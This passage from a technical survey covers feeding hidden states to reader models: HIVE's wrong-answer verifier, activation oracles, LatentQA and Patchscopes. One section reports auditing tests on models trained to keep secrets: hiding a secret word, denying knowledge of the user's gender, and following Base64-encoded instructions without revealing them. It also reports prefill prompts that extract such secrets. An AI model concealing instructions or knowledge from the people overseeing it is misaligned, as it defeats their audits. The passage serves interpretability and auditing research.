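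The added vector occupies its own placeholder position, unlike an ordinary steering vector, so later tokens can attend to that position and an oracle can receive many hidden states, one per placeholder. Meng and colleagues use a similar formula, but scale the direction to the average norm over a span of tokens and multiply it by an adjustable strength $\alpha$.

Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because replacement caused trouble in training. Before injection, the activations at the placeholders grew by a factor of 20 when the injection point was after the first layer and by a factor of 100,000 when it was after the second. For Llama-3.3-70B, injecting after the second layer gave a training loss about 10% lower, and injecting after the first layer lowered performance by 1–11% on three tests. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they saw no significant difference in training loss between the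 two layers.

Bauer and colleagues kept the addition formula after trying to replace the embedding. On Qwen3-8B, every run with replacement did significantly worse, but they say they have no formal ablation. The comparison also changed several things at once, since replacement happens earlier, discards the placeholder's activation and uses a fixed scale. They hypothesize that the injection point matters because activations before the first layer point in very different directions from those in later layers, while those after the first layer are fairly similar from layer to layer. That would fit the small difference Karvonen and colleagues found between the first and second layers of Qwen3-8B, but not the larger one they found in Llama.

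Replacing the activation can work. Karvonen and colleagues also trained an oracle from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that replaced the activation at the first layer, using full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended natural language autoencoders to several layers and positions. This and other changes improved their results on auditing tasks.

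When Bauer and colleagues doubled the injection strength, the overall score improved only marginally, but a score for avoiding false claims rose from 79% to 85%. If $v$ is perpendicular to $h$, $v$ makes up half of the squared length of $h'$ at the original strength and four fifths at double strength. Bauer and colleagues suggest that a language model tends to give tokens roughly equal weight, and that a single token rarely determines a whole answer. A stronger injection may help overcome this tendency. Changing the training questions affected the overall score more than any change to the injection did.

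Injecting the vector much deeper leaves the reader fewer layers in which to process it. Meng and colleagues injected features into Gemma 3 27B and found that 49% of the model's explanations agreed with the reference explanation with injection at layer 16, 40% at layer 31 and 20% at layer 53. But the features came from the same layer where they were injected, and deeper injection also left fewer layers to train, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

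Some image models inject features at several depths. Qwen3-VL sends features from different layers of its image encoder to different layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The later Qwen3.5 dropped this arrangement, according to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026). In an ablation in the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), the arrangement made training converge faster but did not meaningfully improve benchmark results.

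The role of each entry point also depends on the model, so a diagram of the architecture does not show which injected vectors will determine the answer. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, recoloured an object in the features sent to one entry point and left the others unchanged. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, changing the input features altered 65–74% of answers about the object's colour, and changing the deeper features altered none. In DeepStack, the model that introduced this design, changing the deeper features altered 63% of these answers, and changing the input features altered only 5%.

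### Frozen, partly trained and fully trained readers

Freezing the reader keeps experiments easy to interpret and leaves its behaviour on ordinary text unchanged. But the results then depend heavily on the encoder, as the 21-point gap between ClipCap's two mapping networks shows. A frozen reader also cannot learn to use information that its existing layers handle badly.

Adapting the reader with LoRA lets it learn to interpret the vectors, so the encoder doesn't have to do all the learning. HIVE trains its evidence encoder together with a LoRA-adapted reader. Activation oracles have no separate encoder, so all the learning happens in the LoRA weights. Karvonen and colleagues needed only about 10 hours on one H100 processor to train an oracle from Qwen3-8B on a million examples. However, a reader that learns to interpret the vectors also learns the task, and may get better at judging answers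 from the text alone. A fair comparison therefore needs a text-only control with the same LoRA settings and training data.

Meng and colleagues froze the reader's embeddings and every layer up to the injection point, then fine-tuned only the later layers and the output matrix. Training the earlier layers would have changed the space in which their feature directions had meaning.

Full fine-tuning gives the reader the most freedom, but its results depend on the training data. It harmed Frozen, which learned from captions and then had to answer questions. LLaVA's second stage used conversations and questions close to the intended use. Full fine-tuning also makes it harder to tell whether an answer came from the evidence, the reader's original knowledge or the new training.

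### Attention to a prefix that varies

Like a fixed prefix, vectors prepended to a frozen reader cannot change the relative attention weights of the text tokens at the first layer. This limit matters less here because what the prefix adds now depends on the evidence. Suppose the prefix gets 10% of the attention, and two pictures produce prefix averages of (10, 0) and (0, 10). The prefix then adds (1, 0) for the first picture and (0, 1) for the second, and later layers can use the difference. A fixed prefix would have to add nearly the same vector for both.

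A prefix also has to do less to deliver evidence than to teach a skill. The captions used to train Frozen contained no names of people, because the dataset's makers had replaced them with general words such as "person". Yet when Tsimpoukelli and colleagues showed the system a picture of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, it could name the Wright brothers. The prefix only had to convey "aeroplane", because the language model had already learned the rest from text. The researchers selected this example from several attempts, so it shows that the system can answer such questions but not how often it does.

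A prefix's capacity and share of attention are still limited, so the encoder has to produce vectors whose keys attract enough attention. LoRA or full fine-tuning can also change the reader's query and key matrices, so the argument about relative attention no longer holds, even at the first layer.

*All You Need is One* (Liu, Liang and colleagues) found that a model may also attend differently to a vector that depends on the input. In T5-Base, trained soft prompts attended mostly to each other and little to the text. The researchers then placed the average of the input text's vectors in front of the text. The text attended strongly to this vector, and accuracy rose on two tasks without further training. Adding more such vectors gradually removed the gain, and with ten, accuracy fell below its original level. These vectors came from the model's own processing of the same text, so the reader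 did not have to interpret vectors from another representation space. T5's encoder also lets the prefix attend to the text after it. A prefix in a left-to-right reader cannot do that, although the text can still attend to the prefix.

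## Checking answers with a prefix made from hidden states

Zhao and colleagues built HIVE to detect wrong answers. It takes hidden states from a model that has just answered a question and converts some of them into 16 prefix vectors. A second language model, the verifier, receives these vectors along with the question and the answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. Zhao and colleagues also trained a verifier on the text alone, so comparing the two verifiers gives a fairly direct measure of what the hidden states add.

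### Answers from diffusion language models

The target models are diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right. *DeMTS* (2026), another detector for such models, describes them as producing a fixed-length response by denoising it repeatedly. The response typically starts fully masked. At each step, the model predicts the missing tokens, keeps some predictions and masks the rest again, until no masks remain.

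Each position therefore has hidden states at every denoising step, including steps when its token was still undecided. These states may contain signs of error that the finished answer lacks. *DynHD* (2026) reports that how uncertainty changes over the steps is critical for detecting wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues used two diffusion models, Dream-7B-Instruct with 64 denoising steps and LLaDA-8B-Instruct with 32, and limited answers to 32 tokens. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (combining several facts) and NQOpenLike (derived from the Natural Questions benchmark). An answer counted as wrong if it was incorrect or could not be confirmed from the reference answers, so incomplete and irrelevant answers also counted as wrong.

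### From 224 candidates to 16 vectors

One question in the verifier's data asks for the beautiful sister of Castor and Pollux who was the mother of Hermione. The diffusion model answered "Leda", the twins' mother, but the right answer is Helen. The sizes below are for Dream.

HIVE keeps hidden states from the last eight denoising steps. At each step, it takes them from all 28 layers, at the last position of the answer and up to 16 other positions whose tokens changed since the previous step. A fixed random projection, which mixes the entries of a vector without any training, compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers.

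For each layer at each step, HIVE joins the 64 numbers from the last position to the average of those from the changed positions, forming a unit of 128 numbers. Eight steps and 28 layers give 224 units, or 28,672 numbers per answer.

A small network called the selector then scores each unit. Its input is the unit's 128 numbers, plus 16 learned numbers that identify the step and 16 that identify the layer. A softmax turns all 224 scores into weights.

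HIVE keeps the 16 units with the highest scores. Zhao and colleagues trained the selector without labels for which units are informative. They trained it together with a probe that predicts from the selected units whether the answer is wrong, so units that help the prediction come to score higher. A hard choice of 16 units has no useful gradient, so training uses the hard choice to compute the prediction and the soft weights to compute the gradient. In the Leda example, the two highest-ranked units came from layer 27 at steps 2 and 3, counting from zero.

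The evidence encoder turns each of the 16 selected units into one vector with the same dimension as the verifier's embeddings. It also takes the unit's step, layer and weight relative to the other 15 as input. The vectors go before the text in order of score.

The verifier is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adapted with LoRA and trained together with the encoder. Its reply has a fixed format: a decision (0 for wrong, 1 for right), a type of error, a list of the selected units and a one-sentence reason. HIVE computes its score from $z_0$ and $z_1$, the verifier's raw scores for the two digits at the point where it writes the decision:

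$$s_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\exp(z_0)}{\exp(z_0)+\exp(z_1)}$$

If $z_0$ is 2 and $z_1$ is 0.5, the score is 0.82. The score is more useful than the decision alone because an operator can rank answers by it and choose how many to reject.

Zhao and colleagues cite Li and Liang for this kind of conditioning, but HIVE is prefix tuning only in a loose sense. Its vectors enter at the input, as in prompt tuning, and differ for each answer. LoRA also changes the verifier. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) is closer to the original idea of a fixed set of trained vectors. It trains prompt embeddings to help a probe detect wrong answers from hidden states, without passing those states to a second language model. It beats an ordinary linear probe on data similar to the training data.

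### Results against the text-only control

The text-only control uses the same Qwen model, labels, question split and LoRA settings as HIVE's verifier, but receives only the question and the answer. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the verifier, the control and two of the eight other detectors compared. Semantic entropy samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary. CCS is a small network that takes the average hidden state over the answer as input.

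| Target model and questions | Semantic entropy | CCS | Text-only verifier | HIVE | Gain over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, HotpotQA | 81.84 | 89.60 | 89.42 | 91.76 | 2.34 |
| Dream, NQOpenLike | 72.17 | 81.31 | 83.61 | 85.74 | 2.13 |
| Dream, TriviaQA | 81.92 | 88.75 | 88.54 | 92.36 | 3.82 |
| LLaDA, HotpotQA | 78.00 | 87.79 | 89.21 | 90.94 | 1.73 |
| LLaDA, NQOpenLike | 81.24 | 81.46 | 81.11 | 85.71 | 4.60 |
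| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 80.98 | 84.33 | 86.40 | 90.66 | 4.26 |

HIVE scored highest in every setting and beat the text-only verifier by an average of 3.15 points. On Dream's TriviaQA answers, the written decision matched the label 85.3% of the time with the hidden-state evidence and 81.3% without it.

Most of the verifier's improvement over untrained Qwen comes from training on text. Untrained Qwen scored 76.39 on the same answers. Training it on the text raised the score by 12 points, and adding the hidden states raised it by another 4. The selector's own probe, which has no access to the text, scored 84.77. So the hidden states predict errors well by themselves, but much of their information overlaps with what a trained model can get from the text.

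CCS roughly matched the text-only verifier in several settings and slightly beat it in three, although it is a far smaller model and doesn't receive the question and answer as text. HIVE beat both in every setting, which is consistent with the hidden states and the text each revealing some errors that the other misses.

HIVE's gain over the control also held on new datasets. Zhao and colleagues trained both on Dream's TriviaQA answers, then tested them on the other two datasets without further training. HIVE scored 85.32 on HotpotQA and 80.78 on NQOpenLike, compared with 82.47 and 75.68 for the control. However, text-only verifiers trained on the dataset being tested did better than the transferred HIVE, scoring 89.42 and 83.61. Someone with labelled answers from a new dataset would therefore do better to train a text-only verifier on them than to use HIVE trained on the old dataset. *TRE*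 (2026) identifies limited generalisation as a common weakness of trained detectors for diffusion models, and proposes a detector that needs no training.

Generating and checking one answer took 3.24 seconds with HIVE, 31% longer than the 2.47 seconds with the text-only verifier. HIVE also raised peak memory from 42.6 to 47.5 gigabytes. Capturing the hidden states took 0.13 seconds and selecting the units took 0.008, so most of the extra time came after these steps. Part of it was probably spent writing out the list of 16 units, which the text-only verifier does not have to do. Preparing HIVE for each combination of model and dataset took 70 to 190 hours on an H100 processor, including 40 to 70 hours to collect the hidden states. HIVE also needs access to the target model's internals, which users of a commercial model usually lack.

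### What happens when the prefix changes

Zhao and colleagues tested the prefix by removing or altering it. The table gives the AUROC for each version.

| Evidence the verifier receives | Dream, TriviaQA | LLaDA, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 selected units | 92.36 | 90.94 |
| None, verifier trained without a prefix | 88.54 | 89.21 |
| Shuffled evidence | 88.57 | |
| None, verifier trained with a prefix | 86.64 | 85.71 |
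| 16 random units | 85.85 | 84.86 |

The verifier trained without a prefix is the text-only control. It learned to check answers from the text alone, so the gap between its score and the full system's (3.82 points for Dream, 1.73 for LLaDA) is the best estimate of how much the hidden-state evidence adds.

Removing the prefix from a verifier trained with one measures how much that verifier depends on the prefix. The losses, 5.72 and 5.23 points, are larger than the gains over the control because the verifier had learned to use two sources and then lost one, and because its input was unlike any in its training. For LLaDA, the loss is three times the gain. This test alone would therefore greatly overestimate the value of the hidden states.

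The shuffled version tests whether extra prefix positions help regardless of their content. Zhao and colleagues describe it as keeping the prefix the same size while no longer matching the evidence to the answer. It scored almost exactly the same as the text-only control, so the improvement depends on using evidence that belongs to the answer being checked.

The random version contains hidden states from the right answer, but from 16 combinations of step and layer picked at random. It scored lower than using no prefix. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the verifier adds a contribution from the text to one from the prefix, and the text contributes 1.0 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for a right one. Removing the prefix changes both totals by about the same amount, so the wrong answer still scores higher. Random units might contribute −0.5 for the wrong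 answer and 0.5 for the right one, which makes the totals 0.5 and 0.9 and reverses the order.

A verifier that has learned to rely on its prefix is especially vulnerable to this. In the LLaDA test, the researchers left the trained verifier unchanged, so it treated the random units as it had treated selected ones. Training may also have made it rely on the prefix too much, because the selector and the verifier learned from the same questions, and the selected units could have looked more reliable on those questions than they are for new answers.

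Other versions, all tested with Dream on TriviaQA, changed what the selector could use. Taking units only from the final denoising step scored 89.17, and spreading the 16 units evenly over the steps scored 88.34. Both are close to the text-only score of 88.54, so nearly all of the gain depended on choosing freely among steps and layers. Units with only the last position scored 90.48, a gain of 1.94 points over text alone, and units with only the changed positions scored 89.93, a gain of 1.39. These gains add up to nearly the full version's gain of 3.82, which suggests that the two parts overlap little. Leaving out the learned numbers for the step lowered the score by 1.43 points, and leaving out those for the layer lowered it by 0.93.

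### Other explanations for the gain

The verifier's prompt, unlike the control's, also lists the selected combinations of step and layer as text. The selector was trained on the correctness labels and chose these combinations from the hidden states, so the list itself may indicate whether an answer is wrong. If the selector chose layer 27 more often for wrong answers, for example, the verifier could learn this pattern from the list and ignore the vectors. The information would still come from hidden states, so the list does not undermine the claim that they help, but how much of the help comes through the prefix is unclear. A control that kept the list and dropped the vectors would show this. The result for shuffled evidence suggests that the list contributes little, provided that the researchers shuffled only the vectors.

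The prefix may also be an unnecessarily complicated way to combine the two sources. None of the reported comparisons fits a simple formula to the text-only verifier's score and the score of a probe on the hidden states. If such a formula also reached about 92% on Dream's TriviaQA answers, the hidden states would be useful, but a language model would not need to read them.

The control also doesn't receive the target model's token probabilities or any record of how uncertain the model was at each step. Li and colleagues added hidden states to a detector that used five other kinds of evidence. When they removed the signals from generation and repeated sampling, the hidden states added more, but the complete detector got worse. So HIVE's gain over the text alone is probably larger than its gain would be over all the evidence available without hidden states.

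Another concern is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model behind the verifier, also labeled the answers as right or wrong, using the reference answers. Automatic rules then corrected some of its labels. Two people checked 120 answers, and the labels agreed with their final verdicts on 92.5% of them. The verifier could learn the judge's biases as well as which answers are right. The text-only control could too, so the difference between their scores is more trustworthy than either score.

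Each result comes from a single training run, so the variation in scores between runs is unknown. NQOpenLike is also small, with 1,752 test questions and about 300 right answers for each model. The sampling error of an AUROC there is about one point by a standard approximation, compared with a quarter of a point on TriviaQA. All six comparisons show a gain. The chance of that would be 1 in 64 if each comparison were an independent fair coin toss, but settings that share questions are not independent. The effect is therefore fairly certain to be positive, but its size in any one setting is much less certain.

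The reasons the verifier writes are no evidence that it used the prefix. For the Leda answer, the reason it was trained to produce begins "Based on the provided hidden evidence, the base answer is likely hallucinated", then points to the words "Leda (or Leta)". This is a template, and the suspect words came from the judge, which received no hidden states. A verifier that ignored its prefix would learn to write the same sentence. The verifier also writes the decision before the reason, so the reason cannot have affected the score. (A later section deals with invented explanations.)

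### Scoring hidden states without a language model

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses a small transformer, with about 2 million parameters, instead of a language-model reader to pick the best of several solutions to a maths problem. While an ordinary language model writes each solution, the system saves the last layer's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. The scorer processes this short sequence, averages the results and returns one number.

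To train it, Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions per problem and labelled each by its final answer. The loss compares every correct solution with every incorrect solution to the same problem. If the correct one scores $a$ and the incorrect one $b$, the pair contributes

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,b-a}\right)$$

and the loss for the problem is the average over all such pairs. It falls when correct solutions score higher than incorrect ones. Comparing solutions to the same problem also removes an easy shortcut, because a scorer cannot succeed by recognising hard problems.

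The main test gave the scorer eight new solutions and counted how often its first choice was right. The scorer matched or beat a text-reading scorer with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The table compares different inputs for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Input to the scorer | First choice correct (%) | AUROC within a problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
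| Text of the solution | 82.2 | 51.9 |
| Hidden states, last layer | 86.3 | 71.4 |
| Hidden states, last four layers | 86.9 | 72.4 |
| Text and hidden states, last four layers | 86.2 | 70.7 |

Adding text to the hidden states did not help here, whereas in HIVE the combination was clearly best. This is probably because the two systems used different models to read the text. Li and Zhu trained a text encoder of about 2.6 million parameters from scratch, and its AUROC was barely above guessing. HIVE started with a verifier that had already learned a great deal of language and many facts. The table shows that hidden states are a good input for a tiny scorer, but it provides little evidence about what they would add to a model that already reads text well.

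A strong 7-billion-parameter model that reads solutions as text, however, was about level with HSRM on GSM8K and ahead on harder mathematics, especially competition problems from AIME. Li and Zhu had not trained that model on their own samples. HSRM's advantage is that it needs roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation per solution.

Even simpler rules came close to HSRM. Li and Zhu compared it with rules such as choosing the shortest solution or the one with the highest probability. For each of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, they used the rule that turned out to work best. HSRM was ahead in 12, level in two and behind in two, with an average lead of 0.6 points. This comparison favours the rules, because in practice one would have to pick a rule in advance.

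Li and Zhu also repeated their training with different random seeds. In the GSM8K comparison, the AUROC for hidden states typically varied by 0.5 to 2 points between runs. HIVE had far more training data, so its results may be steadier, but variation that large would matter for gains of 2 to 5 points.

As in HIVE, the choice of hidden states made a large difference. When Qwen3-4B reasoned at length before answering, using states from the final answer alone instead of the whole text raised the within-problem AUROC from 67.2% to 88.4%. Li and Zhu suggest that states from the reasoning can reflect a mistake the model later corrects.

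### Stronger readers of the text

The apparent benefit of using hidden states depends heavily on which text reader they are compared with. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested several text readers on the same answers. The answers came from Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

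Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and only responses that had not yet stated a conclusion by then. A linear probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right. Two language models fine-tuned for this task, DeBERTa-v3-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B, received the question and the same 48 tokens as text. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The first column judges each response by the last final answer it gave. The second judges the same responses by the first final answer, because the model often went on writing after it had answered. The third column is a new set of 1,164 harder questions, also judged by the first final answer.

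| Detector | First set | First set, relabelled | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 75.8 | 77.7 | 68.3 |
| DeBERTa, reading the text | 77.0 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reading the text | 55.2 | 61.7 | 65.1 |
| Probability of the tokens written | 51.5 | 52.3 | 53.0 |

The first column would suggest that hidden states add 20 points if Qwen were the only text reader, but the advantage disappears when the comparison is with DeBERTa. However, when stricter labeling changed the labels of 77 of the 1,745 answers in the first set, DeBERTa's AUROC fell almost to the level of guessing. Only 45 of the test answers in that set are wrong, so changing a few labels can shift the score a lot. The second set is better evidence that a text reader can match the probe, because both scored reasonably well there under the stricter labels.

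Question difficulty explains part of the probe's success. On the second set, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the length of the required proof, gave 68.1%, almost the same as the hidden states alone. Adding the hidden states raised this to 73.4%, a gain of 5.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 10.9). To hold difficulty constant, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and DeBERTa did so in 72%.

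Two detectors with equal scores may detect different errors. CCS and the text-only verifier scored almost the same on Dream's TriviaQA answers, but HIVE, which uses both kinds of input, scored nearly four points higher than either. Kirin's results therefore do not rule out a gain from combining the probe with DeBERTa. The closest test of such a combination used a much simpler text classifier based on word and character counts. When question difficulty was included both with and without hidden states, adding hidden states improved the score by 1.4 points. The interval, from −2.3 to 5.0, includes gains as large as HIVE's.

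Once the model had finished four answers to a question, the early probe no longer helped decide which ones to accept. Kirin's baseline for that decision included the four answers' agreement, length and probability. HIVE's text-only control did not use repeated samples. The comparison included semantic entropy, which does use them, only as a separate detector.

Better training can also improve a text reader about as much as HIVE's hidden states did. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether other models' answers were right. One reader trained on the answers of eight models beat eight readers that each specialised in a single model, by 4.1 AUROC points on average. The researchers also tested whether a model is better at judging its own answers than another model is. Given only the question, Llama3-70B was 77.6% accurate at predicting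 whether its own answer would be right, and Qwen2.5-72B was 78.2% accurate at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answer would be right.

In *Grounding Probes* (2026), observer models read text that another model, the target, generated. Probes on the observers' hidden states scored 87.9% to 89.4%, better than asking the same observers for a verdict. These probes need only the text, not access to the target. A prompted verdict is therefore too weak a baseline for judging what the target's own hidden states add.

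Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage for a model's own states in standard tests, but those tests may have hidden one because pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. The researchers therefore also tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The model's own states then gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which grew from the early-to-middle layers onward, but none on mathematics at any depth. The probes used hidden states from before the model answered, so they could not detect mistakes made while writing the answer. HIVE's tests are all factual, and Ashuach and colleagues also used two of its three datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. A gain of a few points on these tests is plausible, but there is less reason to expect one for mathematical answers when the verifier is already a strong reader.

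## Answering questions about another model's hidden states

HIVE's verifier only predicts whether an answer is wrong. A more general reader model would take hidden states and any question in words, and reply in words. This task takes its name from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026), since "latents" is another word for hidden states. An auditor might ask what role the target model is playing, what it has concluded about the user, or what it is trying to conceal. A linear probe cannot answer these open questions because it tests for one property chosen in advance.

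### Injection without training

The earliest methods for answering questions about hidden states needed no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) ran a model on one prompt, saved the hidden state at a single token and layer, and copied it into a second run on a different prompt. The second prompt determines what kind of information is extracted from the hidden state. For example, they could put the hidden state for a country's name at X in "The capital of X is" and see whether the model completed the sentence correctly.

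They also used the method to trace how a model identifies what a name refers to. They took the hidden state at the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers and had the model describe each one. The descriptions from early layers were of Great Britain, those from later layers were of the Great Depression, and only those from still later layers were of Alexander the Great. Across 12 tests of factual and common-sense knowledge, the method beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five others.

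However, the layers after the injection keep computing and can add information. If injecting the hidden state for "France" produces the answer "Paris", the model can get from one to the other, but the hidden state may not have contained "Paris". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method guarantees only that nothing from the original prompt except the hidden state reaches the second run.

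Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, put the hidden state where a message would normally be, in a prompt that asks the model to repeat or summarise the message. They also proposed a way to tell which words of the description come from the hidden state. Each word $t_i$ gets a relevancy score:

$$\text{score}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the description so far, and $h$ is the hidden state. Suppose the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If "Mount" has a probability of 0.60 with the hidden state and 0.01 without it, its score is 0.59. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.90 with the hidden state and 0.88 without it, its score is only 0.02, because the earlier words already make it likely. (These numbers are invented.) A low score does not prove that the hidden state lacked the information,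 since "Everest" might score low just because it often follows "Mount".

Chen and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of events in a text-based game. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat had to choose between two possible states of an object, given only a hidden state from the last mention of that object. It was right 60–80% of the time, depending on the layer, and did about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples.

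### Training a reader to answer questions

Pan and colleagues, who first released their work in 2024, consider untrained injection brittle because hidden states don't match ordinary embeddings, so they trained the reader. No collection of hidden states labelled with their meanings was available for training, so they made one by giving the target model instructions that change its behaviour. For example, they might tell the target to imagine that it is a pirate and say what colour the sky is, then ask the reader how the assistant will speak. The right answer is "Like a pirate". They used OpenAI's o1-preview to write the instructions and the questions. The resulting 16,732 examples cover goals, personas, and facts stated in the prompt.

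The hidden states at the word "pirate" still contain much of that word's embedding, so a reader that receives them could answer by doing little more than copying it. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes left out the instruction's hidden states and supplied only those from the question about the sky. These can still reveal the persona, because attention moves information from the instruction to later tokens.

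In the main test, the target was instructed to pretend to be one of 25 well-known people or characters. The reader received hidden states from the user's messages only, while GPT-4 received the whole conversation except that instruction. When the list mixed scientists, politicians and fictional characters, the reader's accuracy in identifying the persona was 2.7 points higher than GPT-4's. When everyone on the list was a scientist, it was 18.7 points higher. In one conversation, the target hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fits both Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. GPT-4 could not tell them apart, but the reader gave details specific to Shannon. SelfIE, which needs no training, trailed the reader by more than 75 points on both lists.

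GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because the target had processed the name "Claude Shannon" and GPT-4 never received it. The test therefore shows that a reader can recover part of a prompt from later hidden states. That would be useful to an auditor who cannot obtain the prompt, but it is a smaller achievement than reporting something the target inferred.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues wanted their activation oracles to answer questions unlike those seen in training, so they trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds.

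| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which words came just before or just after the tokens whose hidden states it receives |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true |
| System prompts | 64,000 | Questions about the target's instructions, from the data of Pan and colleagues |

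Context prediction needs no labels because the answers come from the text itself, so the researchers could produce as many examples as they liked. Half the examples came from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. For classification, they usually injected only one hidden state from near the end of the text, because the oracle could have used the whole sequence to reconstruct the text and classify that instead.

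Training on more varied data improved results, as did training on more data. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B, one set of 400,000 examples contained only classification and system prompts, while another of the same size was 60% context prediction. The mixed set gave better results on most tests, and the full set of one million examples gave better results still.

All the hidden states used in training came from the original target model. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on fine-tuned copies of that model, which contained information that the original lacked.

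### Models trained to keep a secret

Three of the tests use models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The Taboo models, made from Gemma 2 9B, give hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never say it. The word does not appear in their training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints. Two other Gemma models, one that treats the user as a man and one that treats the user as a woman, deny knowing the user's gender. In the third test, Llama 3.3 70B receives an ordinary request along with an instruction encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The model follows both but does not reveal what the encoded instruction says.

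Karvonen and colleagues prompted each model to reveal its secret, collected its hidden states and asked the oracle a single question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" In a fourth test, described below, they asked the oracle what a model had been fine-tuned on. The table compares the oracle with the best earlier method that uses hidden states and with methods that use only prompts.

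| Test | Activation oracle | Best earlier method using hidden states | Methods using only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% | No better than the oracle |
| Hidden instruction | 59% | 52% | Over 90% |
| Subject of fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 | Slightly lower |

The oracle also identified the user's supposed gender 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The oracle guessed the secret word correctly only about one time in five, but that was five times as often as the earlier method. The earlier method used the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the model's final matrix to find the tokens that score highest. A language model with 4 billion parameters then guessed the secret word from those tokens. The oracle had 9 billion parameters and its own training, so part of its lead may come from guessing better.

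The choice of token also had a large effect. An oracle trained only on the system-prompt data found 4.4% of the secret words from the hidden states of the whole prompt, and 21.6% from those of the single token that opens the assistant's reply. That difference is as large as the one between the oracle and the logit lens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the best tokens may be hard to identify in a real audit, where nobody knows the right answer.

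Prompting was much better than the oracle at revealing the hidden instruction. The most effective prompts start the target's reply for it, with words such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. In an online discussion of the work, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the target's hidden states may not contain the full instruction until a prompt makes it decode the whole string, because the target had only partially learned to follow encoded instructions. It scored about 50% on new ones, compared with about 15% before training. Cywiński and colleagues describe a related problem for all methods that use hidden states. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without using the secret, which may then be missing from the hidden states for that reply.

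The fine-tuning test used six models that Karvonen and colleagues had trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave each model and its original version the same harmless request for a joke and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The oracle described the differences ten times, although its training had included only ordinary hidden states. An agent based on GPT-5 used the descriptions to work out what the model had been trained on. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but did not notice that the advice was harmful.

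The earlier method, Activation Difference Lens, also scored 2, but it needed about 100 trial runs to adjust its settings, while the oracle needed none. There was little else to find in the models, because half of their training data was ordinary conversation and only one of the six gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a significant rate.

### The text-inversion objection

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether correct answers from such readers reveal anything about the target model. Suppose the target processes the words "United States", and the reader, given the hidden states, correctly names the currency as the dollar. This doesn't show that the target was representing the dollar, because the reader could have used text inversion, recovering the words "United States" and supplying "dollar"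 from its own knowledge. In that case the hidden states added nothing, since anyone who ran the target already has its input text.

Li and colleagues argue that a model can answer the usual test questions from the text alone. They used six sets of questions from earlier work, about subjects such as currencies, athletes and the makers of products. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the method and data of Pan and colleagues, answered 64% correctly from hidden states. The ordinary version of Llama, given only the text, also answered 64% correctly. For Ministral 8B, the scores were 68% from the text and 61% from hidden states. With both models, Patchscopes scored much lower than the text alone. High scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence that a reader has learned anything from the target beyond what was in the target's input.

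The next premise is that a reader can recover the text from hidden states. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from hidden states, then gave its reconstructions to the ordinary Llama, whose accuracy again averaged 64%. Reconstruction from a single hidden state was less successful, but answers based on those reconstructions still matched Patchscopes on about half of the question sets.

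These results show that text inversion is possible, but not that readers do it. The remaining premise is that the reader fills in the answer from its own knowledge instead of the target's. Usually we cannot tell which knowledge it used, because the reader starts as a copy of the target and has the same knowledge. Li and colleagues separated the two sources with PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people. They fine-tuned the target on biographies that give each person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. The target then processed a prompt that named a person but gave none of these facts, and the reader, which had not been trained on the biographies, was asked for them.

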